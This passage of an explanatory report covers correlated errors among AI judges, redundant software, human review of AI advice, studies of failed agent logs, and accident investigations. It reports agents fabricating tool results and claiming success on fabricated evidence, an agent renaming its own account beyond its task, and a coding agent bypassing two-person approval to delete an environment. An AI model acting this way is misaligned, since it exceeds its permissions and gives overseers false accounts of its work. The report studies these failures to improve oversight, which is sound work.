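The weaker model scores 64, although it answered only 60 questions correctly. If its wrong answers matched the judge's only by chance, the judge would mark 5 of them as correct instead of 9, and the score would be 60. A stronger model might answer 95 questions correctly, 78 of which the judge also gets right. The judge is also wrong on 3 of the 5 questions this model misses, and marks perhaps 2 of those answers as correct. The stronger model therefore scores about 80, and the true gap of 35 points shrinks to 16. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, with especially inflated scores for models from the judge's own company.

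For a factory or an office, the 9 credited errors matter more than the ranking, because they pass the check and the judge rates them no lower than right answers.

Newer AI judges still tend to make the same errors as one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five judges that score texts against a rubric, or list of criteria. Two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The other three are language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before they answer. Despite these differences, when Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

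Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated what would happen if a decision model passed its uncertain verdicts to a language model. Even when they chose the cut-off for "uncertain" in hindsight, this raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Using each company's more expensive model as the second judge didn't increase the gain.

That study counts a judgement as wrong if it differs from human ratings, many of which are matters of taste, such as the quality of an essay. On most of the graded scales, most of the judges were stricter than the human raters, so some of the shared errors may reflect a shared standard. The two designs are also more alike than they look, because the Decider is an adapted language model too. An organisation that wants a second opinion still gets the same opinion again, whether the cause is a shared standard or a similar design.

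Models may also favour their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Correlated errors would explain at least part of this preference, because a model that overlooks the key finding when it writes a report will probably not notice that it is missing when it reads the report.

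### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers met this problem forty years earlier. Duplicating hardware works well because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same doesn't automatically hold for design faults in software. Engineers hoped to get around this with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the versions vote.

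Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

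Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on 0.07% of the inputs. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. With independent failures at that average rate, the chance of eight failing together even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working alone still make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the programmers which parts had been most difficult, the answers were very similar.

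The experiment drew criticism for years, mostly from Avižienis, co-author of the standard taxonomy of faults and failures, and his former students. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually, without strict isolation rules or proper testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Their own study had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance.

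In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still cause failures on the same input, and a vote then fails just as badly. A team led by NASA had tested 20 programs from four universities, developed in much the same way as the critics', and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

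Knight and Leveson concluded only that failures were not independent, and on that point they clearly had the stronger argument. Their figures also show that voting reduces failures. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while three programs that voted failed on about 0.004%, a seventeenfold improvement. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 400-fold. In the NASA experiment, voting cut failures about thirtyfold. As in the beta-factor model, an extra checker still helps, but shared failures limit how much.

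Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that the idea is topical again because AI has made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Programs written by copies of one model would probably share more faults than the 27 students' programs did. Adding versions also does not protect against an error in the specification, just as extra inspectors with the same checklist would not have caught the battery plant's wrong limit.

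### When a different kind of checker helps

A person and an AI system seem to differ more than two AI systems do. Chanda and colleagues report their results in enough detail to calculate how much the physicians' unaided errors overlapped with CORA's.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 | 48 |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 | 44 |

The physician and CORA were both wrong in 44 of the 736 decisions, or 6.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.7%. The correlation between their errors was about 0.15, so by the formula for the effective number, the two together were equivalent to about 1.7 independent checks. Nobody has measured the effective number for a pair of AI judges on these questions, but the overlaps found by Kim, Garg and colleagues and by Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that it would be lower.

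The physicians didn't make full use of CORA's advice. The table implies that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the physicians with its help. They rejected correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have saved them from an error, and gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with similar results. Physicians working with a language model did not reliably beat the model alone in any of them. The trade magazine *Medical Economics* describes a review of 52 clinical studies that reached the same conclusion about medical AI in general.

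The physicians were much less accurate than CORA, but their unaided answers were right in 48 of the 92 decisions that CORA got wrong. A weaker checker can therefore catch about half of a stronger system's errors, provided that the checker records an answer before seeing the machine's. Somebody then has to investigate the disagreements by some other means, which in this study would have meant looking at 30% or more of all decisions. That much work may be worthwhile when an error could start fires in thousands of cars.

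Warning people about doubtful advice takes fewer resources. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. All of them received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

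So AI checkers can help a person catch errors, at least when the checkers come from several model families. But the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and the three rating models weren't especially likely to share them. Other models are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the traffic light may well be green in that case. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general warning.

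### Six cases compared with six months

No experiment described here comes close to the situation of the battery plant's manager, who saw a pass rate of 99% every day for four months. The most important difference is how rarely routine work goes wrong. The Pakistani trial collected answers to 264 cases. If one recommendation in 1,000 had been wrong, the chance of any wrong recommendation among them would have been about one in four. Researchers therefore have to make errors common, which gives participants a reason for suspicion that reviewers in routine work don't have. In this respect, short experiments probably make people look more vigilant than they are.

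Other differences work in the opposite direction. Participants in a trial meet the system for the first time, while a doctor who has used it for months may have learned where it tends to fail. A real doctor can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, one of the few randomised trials in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but little evidence of how many wrong suggestions the physicians would have caught, because the trial planted none.

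Long use of AI may also change the human checker. Medical Economics mentions that endoscopists who worked with AI assistance have shown signs of losing skill. Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgement moved towards the machine's within 300 trials, a number a busy reviewer could complete in a day or two. If both effects occur in routine work, a reviewer would catch fewer errors each month and increasingly miss the same ones as the machine. A test on the reviewer's first day would not detect either change. To measure them, an organisation would need to know where some of the errors are, for example by planting harmless test errors in normal work over many months.

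## Studies of recorded AI agent failures

To learn which mistakes AI agents make when nobody plants one, researchers read the step-by-step logs of runs that went wrong.

### An agent that waited for 81 turns

Wang, Wen and colleagues open *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* with a run from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, but addressed it to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

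A final score would show only that the task failed, and an agent that had done nothing would have scored the same. The log also shows that the agent changed an account in a shared system, which somebody would have to repair, and that the run stayed stuck because the agent believed Alex had received the question. An engineer who reads the log can see that the agent needed narrower permissions and a rule for when to give up.

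### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues then examined 95 other failed runs by teams of AI agents. Eighty-eight came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions, and seven came from a second, mixed collection. A separate instance of Anthropic's model Claude read each log in full and filled in a form with 38 fields. It looked for the seed error and recorded where the wrong information went, whether anything in the log contradicted it, and how the agents responded. Every entry about a step had to cite a place in the log so that readers could check it.

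In the Who&When runs, the median seed error came 18% of the way through. In 42% of all 95 runs, the seed error was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26% it was a fabrication, such as the result of a lookup that no agent had performed.

In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. Agents acted on this evidence in seven of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. Together, these 60 runs make up 88% of the runs that had such evidence. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

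An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). No response fully removed the wrong belief, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the belief that caused the problem, so the same loop came back in a different form.

### Controls that might have reached the errors

For each run, Claude also judged which kinds of control would have detected the error and been able to act on it, and which one was the most direct. The table lists the main controls.

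| Control | Runs it could have reached (of 95) | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents left unused | 70 | 11 |
| Task, limits and acceptance criteria fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Record of the source of each stored fact | 36 | 20 |
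| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests of the result | 20 | 8 |
| Saved earlier states | 1 | 0 |

The high figure for an independent judge adds little to the earlier finding. If 72% of the logs contain contrary evidence, a judge who by definition reads that evidence will catch errors in about as many logs, but a real judge might also overlook it.

Lineage was the most direct control more often than any other, mainly because a rule against storing facts without a source would have rejected the fabrications. The rule would do less to prevent misreadings, such as the wrong weld limit in the fictional battery plant, which came from a good source that the engineer had misread.

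Engineers often recover from a software failure by returning the system to a saved earlier state. In 35 runs, Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the seed error would have been enough. In 56 runs, the plan, the task description or a stopping rule was at fault, and the restored agent would have followed it again. At the battery plant, a planning agent restored to the moment before it wrote the line instructions would read 95 °C in the settings and copy it again. In the other four runs, the error had already corrupted state that the agent shared with others.

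Restoring an agent also does not undo its effects on the outside world. The renamed account would keep its wrong name, and an agent that has lost its memory of a payment may pay twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials.

In the table, saved states get credit for only one run, although restoring a saved state would have been enough in 35. This is probably because a saved state doesn't show that there is an error or when it entered, and somebody has to know both before restoring one.

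These are judgements about logs, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. No person checked a sample of Claude's annotations, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs. In *MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden errors in agent logs, two people rechecked 45 logs that an AI model had annotated and found 21 errors the model had missed. Only five of the 21 turned up in both people's checks, so human annotators miss errors too.

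The 95 runs can't show what a supervisor would have noticed, because they included no people and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. Many of the agents ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and current models may well use contrary evidence more often.

The sample also contains only failed runs, so the complete lack of successful corrections is less striking than it sounds. If an agent had noticed its error, dropped the wrong belief and finished the task, the run would have counted as a success and been left out of the collections.

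### Coding agents that failed and coding agents that recovered

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers both failed and successful runs. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, worked on 89 command-line tasks over 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

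The researchers marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error that determined the failure, the "lock-in" after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median positions were steps 7, about 12 and about 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps, so the detection delay was around ten steps. The agent usually had fewer steps in which to recover than the gap between steps 7 and 12 suggests. In half the runs it had at most one step between the decisive error and lock-in, while in 239 runs it had more than ten.

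In one run, an agent using GPT-5 tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing a message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. It first got an error message about not being in a repository at step 23, when it tried to record its work there. As at the battery plant, the steps in between looked like normal progress.

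Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. If these last two percentages cover only runs that had a sign, agents responded in about 56% of all such runs, so they ignored these signs much less often than a sample of failed runs suggests.

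The gap between 92% and 37% probably exaggerates how much responding helps. In failed runs, a response counted only if it came before lock-in, but the first sign typically appeared after lock-in, so some of these agents may have had nothing to respond to in time.

The two studies broadly agree on causes. Zhao and colleagues attributed 58% of decisive errors to information that the agent had or could easily have checked but ignored, forgot or misread. Only 33% came from a lack of knowledge or ability, and most of the rest came from obstacles in the environment. The largest single cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption.

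In 26% of the failed runs, the agent's final report claimed success based on fabricated evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. A manager who read only the agents' reports would have missed many of the failures.

An error that is obvious in hindsight can be hard to recognise as it happens. Zhao and colleagues gave another model the opening parts of 600 runs without telling it the outcomes. Even when given the task's main requirements, it recognised only 29% of the cases that had already locked in. Claude found contrary evidence in 72% of runs, but that figure should be read with caution because Claude was reading logs of known failures.

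### What the failure categories describe

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 types. Problems of system design, such as repeating finished steps, made up 44.2% of the failures counted. Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input, made up 32.3%, and poor checking of the work made up 23.5%. The researchers developed the categories from 150 logs, and an AI model then labelled a set of 1,642 logs. Three human annotators agreed closely when applying the categories, but that test covered only 15 logs.

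The categories mostly describe symptoms. Wang and colleagues applied them to their own 95 runs and found "incorrect verification" in 44. The cause was a wrong decision in 16 of those runs, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handover between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a faulty task description in 2. A verifier would need to check a fact's source to catch some of these errors and reread the user's original request to catch others, so the percentages are a poor guide to where an organisation should put its checks.

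The kinds of failure also depend on how a team works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that repeated steps and lost conversation histories are failures of agents that share a process. They don't arise in the same form when each agent works for a different owner and keeps its own records.

### Naming the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created the Who&When collection to test whether AI models can identify which agent engineers need to fix after a failure. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

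This definition is hard to apply when a run contains more than one error. Suppose an agent makes a harmless slip at step 3 and a fatal mistake at step 10. Zhang and colleagues assume that correcting a step makes all later steps go right as well, so the harmless slip counts as the decisive error. If the later steps instead stay as they were, step 10 counts as the decisive error. But a run with two separate fatal mistakes then has no decisive error, because correcting either one leaves the other. Such cases may be common, since in 34 of their 95 runs Wang and colleagues found a second, independent error whose effects also reached the failure.

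Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 runs and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. GPT-4o was then tested on whether it could reproduce the labels. At best, it found the right agent 53.5% of the time, when it read the whole log at once, and the right step 14.2% of the time, when it read the log one step at a time. The paper's baselines for random guessing average 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so GPT-4o was hardly better than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, its accuracy was close to zero.

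Newer models still have trouble finding the first mistake in a run. In TRAVERSE, a 2026 test cited by Wang and colleagues, the best of six leading models found it in fewer than a third of the runs. Attribution is more accurate when results are combined across many failures. All three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one team, which may be enough to decide what to improve first.

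The labels are part of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues placed the seed error at the step that human experts had labelled the decisive error in only 40 of 88 runs. In 37 they placed it earlier, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that annotators can reasonably disagree because they have different ideas of how an agent should have approached the task.

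In *CodeTracer* (2026), pairs of annotators had an agreement score of 0.73 on the critical step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues report at least 0.94 for their three time points. But Zhao and colleagues' annotators reviewed the same draft by Claude, and two people who start from the same draft will probably agree more often, including on its mistakes.

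Sometimes no agent is to blame. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The experts blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25. Wang and colleagues found the crashes by searching the raw logs, so this finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

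Planting errors in a benchmark avoids disputes over the right answer, but it can also leave clues to where the errors are. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a benchmark in which planting an error also stopped the agent from recording its reasoning afterwards. The last step with any recorded reasoning was the planted error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on this benchmark had apparently learned to detect where the reasoning stopped. They scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added text after the error.

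Xu and Gao also compared planted and natural errors in a second benchmark. GPT-4.1 and a simple program that used only the words of the current step each found 50.3% of the errors overall.

| | Planted errors found | Natural errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based program | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The test had only 55 natural errors, and all the coding failures were planted, so the type of task may explain some of the difference. Still, a tool's success with planted errors is weak evidence that it will find the ones agents make themselves.

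### Incidents from actual use

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* sorts 695 incidents that affected people outside a laboratory into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. The incidents come from two public collections based largely on media reports.

Several of these incidents show amplification or common-cause failure. An agent from Lovable, a service that builds web applications, wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

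In December 2025, an Amazon engineer assigned a bug to the company's coding agent, Kiro. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro had inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass this rule. It deleted and recreated the environment, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In another case, the consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after the report was published.

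A failure enters a collection of AI agent incidents only if somebody notices it and makes it public, and it then attracts enough attention for a curator to add it. This reporting bias can make a rare kind of failure look more common than a frequent one. Suppose that agents cause 1,000 conspicuous failures, such as deleted databases, and 10,000 quiet ones, such as slightly wrong settings. If one in 100 conspicuous failures becomes public but only one in 10,000 quiet ones does, the collection will contain ten conspicuous failures and one quiet one. Quiet failures will then make up about 9% of the records, although they were about 91% of all the failures.

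The overlap between the two collections gives a rough idea of how many incidents both miss. In a sample of incidents with "agent" in the title, one collection had 20, the other had 16, and six were in both, which makes 30 different incidents. If the collections had picked up incidents independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, and 23 would be missing from both. The true total is probably higher, because both collections rely on the news and so tend to miss the same cases. The estimate also covers only incidents that could have become public.

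Comparisons within the collection can also mislead. Nobody noticed the error in time in 25% of the incidents where a person took part in each step, compared with 16% of those where the agent worked largely on its own. This difference is not good evidence that errors by autonomous agents are easier to notice, because the collection leaves out errors that nobody ever found. A reader can spot an invented quotation in a published report, while an error in a long automated run may go undiscovered. The more autonomous incidents are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems.

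The researchers acknowledge these biases and treat their counts as a description of what people have reported. They also left out failures that stayed entirely among agents, and most of the incidents they collected involve software. An error like the battery plant's would probably not appear in their collection until the packs failed.

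## Investigations of accidents in which errors ran unnoticed

Incident collections usually give each case only a few sentences. Accident investigators can demand internal records, take wreckage apart and question witnesses under oath, so they can often trace an error from one person or machine to the next. Official bodies have examined three of the cases below at length. A trading firm lost over $460 million after 45 minutes of unwanted trades, an accounting system helped to convict about 1,000 people, and an airliner lost a panel in flight. These cases involved ordinary software and factory work, not AI agents. Two military cases from 2026 did involve AI, but most of what is known about them comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists.

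### Turner's incubation period

For *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 official reports on accidents in Britain. Before most of the disasters, events had been at odds for months or years with what people believed about the dangers around them, but people had either missed the signs or not put them together. Turner called this the **incubation period**. It ends with a precipitating event, such as a fire or a collision, that makes the old beliefs impossible to keep.

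One of Turner's main examples is a railway accident at Hixon in Staffordshire in January 1968. A road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer was moving slowly over a level crossing when an express train hit it, killing 11 people. The crossing's new automatic barriers came down only 24 seconds before a train arrived, but the transporter needed about a minute to cross. Its crew was worried that the load might touch the overhead electric wires. Turner called this kind of distraction a decoy, meaning a real danger that takes up people's attention while a worse one goes unseen. The same haulage company had had a narrow escape at a similar crossing 14 months earlier, and the railway had dismissed its letter about the incident.

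The letter shows how an incubation period can differ from a detection delay. The haulier had detected the problem in 1966, but the people who could have changed the crossings didn't accept that there was one. Turner found that organisations often dismissed warnings from outsiders, assuming that outsiders knew less than the professionals. In other cases, different people each held information that would have alarmed them if they had seen it all together.

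### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router, SMARS, began flooding the market with unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its 2013 *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* traces the problem back to 2003.

1. SMARS received "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for the stock exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.
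2. A counter told Power Peg to stop once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written rule that required a check.

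When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch still started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because the counter no longer stopped it. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, about 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

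By the end, according to the order quoted by Courthouse News, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of 80 stocks than it had sold, and sold about $3.15 billion more of 74 others than it had bought. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

If the seed error is the last mistake before the trouble began, it was the missed server. Feldman's summary for law students, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, gives equal space to the counter that nobody retested, a mistake made seven years earlier. Neither mistake was enough alone, so either could reasonably be called the seed error. A working counter would have stopped the eighth server after each order even though it was using the wrong function, and the broken counter would have stayed harmless if all eight servers had had the new code.

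From about 8:01 on the morning of the accident, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The investment news site Advisor.ca reported that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. Nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before trading opened. After that, staff could watch Knight's positions on a screen, but it didn't show the limits for each account and had no automatic alarm.

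Staff soon knew something was wrong, but not what. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then also started running Power Peg, so the attempted fix spread the error. Going back to an earlier version is the standard response to a bad software update, and it would have been right if the new code had been at fault.

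In an earlier incident, in October 2011, Knight mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight corrected that fault but didn't consider whether its other controls would stop a similar one. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* interprets the order as calling for controls that halt a system when its behaviour becomes abnormal. Such a control would only need to detect that a router was trading far more than Knight's customers had ordered, not that Power Peg was the cause.

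### Horizon and the missing money

The failure at Knight Capital was obvious to everyone within minutes. Failures at the British Post Office were also visible from the start, but managers attributed them to the wrong cause for about twenty years.

From 1999, post office branches used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Subpostmasters ran most of these branches as independent businesses, and their contracts made them liable for missing money. Bugs made Horizon report shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office demanded the money from subpostmasters and often prosecuted them. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, about 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015.

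Horizon had many bugs, which affected different branches at different times, so no single bug was the seed error. All the later mistaken judgments depended on the belief that Horizon's figures showed how much money a branch ought to have. An auditor who visited a branch counted the cash, which is a measurement of ground truth, but then compared the count with a figure from Horizon. Investigators, prosecutors and courts relied on the same figure. Their agreement added little evidence, since none of them had an independent record of what the branch had sold.

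The way subpostmasters dealt with shortfalls also helped to hide them. Many covered the shortfalls with their savings, so the accounts balanced and showed no sign of a bug. Others pleaded guilty to false accounting so that prosecutors would drop a charge of theft. In the statistics, a repayment or a guilty plea looked like an admission. Subpostmasters who rang the helpline often recalled being told that nobody else had such problems. They could not check this from their own branch, but the Post Office could see every branch.

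English law made the error harder to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors using a computer record as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer was working unless the defence produced some evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence about Horizon's bugs.

A good general record for reliability did not rule out software error in the cases that were prosecuted. Suppose that 12,000 branches each draw up their accounts once a month and the software gets 99.9% of them right. Of the 144,000 sets of accounts produced each year, 144 would still be wrong, while convictions averaged about 60 a year. That accuracy would justify trusting an average set of accounts, but prosecutors dealt with accounts that showed a large unexplained shortfall, where software errors would be far more common.

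People at the Post Office and Fujitsu had seen evidence that Horizon could make errors. In 2010, staff of both organisations discussed a bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches, and warned in their notes that it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Sir Wyn Williams, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2025 that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*.

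People outside the Post Office did the most to uncover the errors. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Independent investigators hired by the Post Office reported two bugs in 2013. The Post Office kept defending its Horizon system until December 2019, when the High Court ruled, in a case brought by 555 claimants, that bugs in the system had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It mattered that so many claimants joined together, because theft could explain one person's shortfall, but hundreds of similar reports suggested a common cause.

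Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report* says the inquiry involved 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses and more than 270,000 documents. Volume 1 deals with the harm to victims and their compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists what managers at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, and when, among the further topics. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest of the report. Those findings matter here because better monitoring might have helped if managers failed to see the pattern. If some of them saw it and kept quiet, the error had already been found, and the twenty-year delay was mostly due to the organisation's resistance to admitting it.

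### The door plug and the missing record

In both of these cases a record somewhere was wrong. The Boeing case turned on a record that nobody made.

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel blew out of its side at about 14,830 feet. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use as an extra exit. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in its 2025 final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug*.

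The aircraft's body came by rail from Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier in Kansas, to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Inspectors there found badly fitted rivets, and workers had to open the plug to repair them. When workers closed it again in September 2023, they left out all four bolts that keep it from sliding upwards. Even one bolt would have kept the plug on, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout*.

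Boeing's rules required anyone who removed such parts to create a removal record, and an open record would have made an inspector check the parts after somebody refitted them. Nobody created one, so the factory's official records were the same as if the plug had stayed shut since it arrived, and there was no reason to inspect it. At the fictional battery plant, somebody could in principle have found the wrong limit by comparing the settings with the test report, whereas at Renton somebody would have had to ask why an entry was missing.

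On 19 September 2023, Boeing employees exchanged messages about refitting the cabin interior and attached a photograph of the closed plug. It shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty. The employees were discussing the interior, so they had no particular reason to look at the bolts. Wall panels then covered the plug, which worked its way upwards over the following months as the aircraft made about 150 flights.

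The delay was 108 days, close to the battery plant's four months. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days, so the recordings of the work were gone when investigators asked for them, and the NTSB never established who had opened the plug. An organisation that deletes its logs sooner than its errors usually surface will tend to lose the records it needs to investigate them.

Besides the missing bolts, the NTSB found that Boeing hadn't given workers enough training and guidance to follow the parts-removal process. Only one of the 24 members of the factory's door team had opened a plug before, and that person was on holiday. In *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, the NTSB also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with parts removal.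 In Turner's terms, the incubation period had started well before work on this aircraft began.

### The nuclear parts that were not on the ship

The two military cases more closely resemble the networks of people and AI where this kind of error now spreads, but nobody has published a full investigation of either.

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It described a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying components for nuclear weapons. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' retelling, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Mehta reports in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*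 that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation.

Accounts of the seed error differ slightly. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, or cargo list, and the chatbot guessed wrong. The Straits Times attributes the misidentification to the analyst. Both can be true if the analyst reported the chatbot's guess as a finding. People who received the report would then see an intelligence report rather than a chatbot's reading of a cargo list. If Raw Story's account is right, the analyst already had the best available evidence against the claim, the manifest itself, although smugglers do falsify manifests.

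Newspapers and websites in several countries repeated the story within about a day. Schuler (2026) reported it for the shipping industry in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* added "entirely false" to the headline. All of them rely on CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. Treating the articles as separate confirmations would repeat the mistake of the battery plant's technician, who found 95 °C in five places and took them as separate confirmations.

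Still, this is the only one of the five cases in which somebody caught the error before it did damage. It would be useful to know whether a routine check caught it or somebody happened to be suspicious, since only a routine check would give much reassurance that an error in the next report would be caught too.

### The school in Minab

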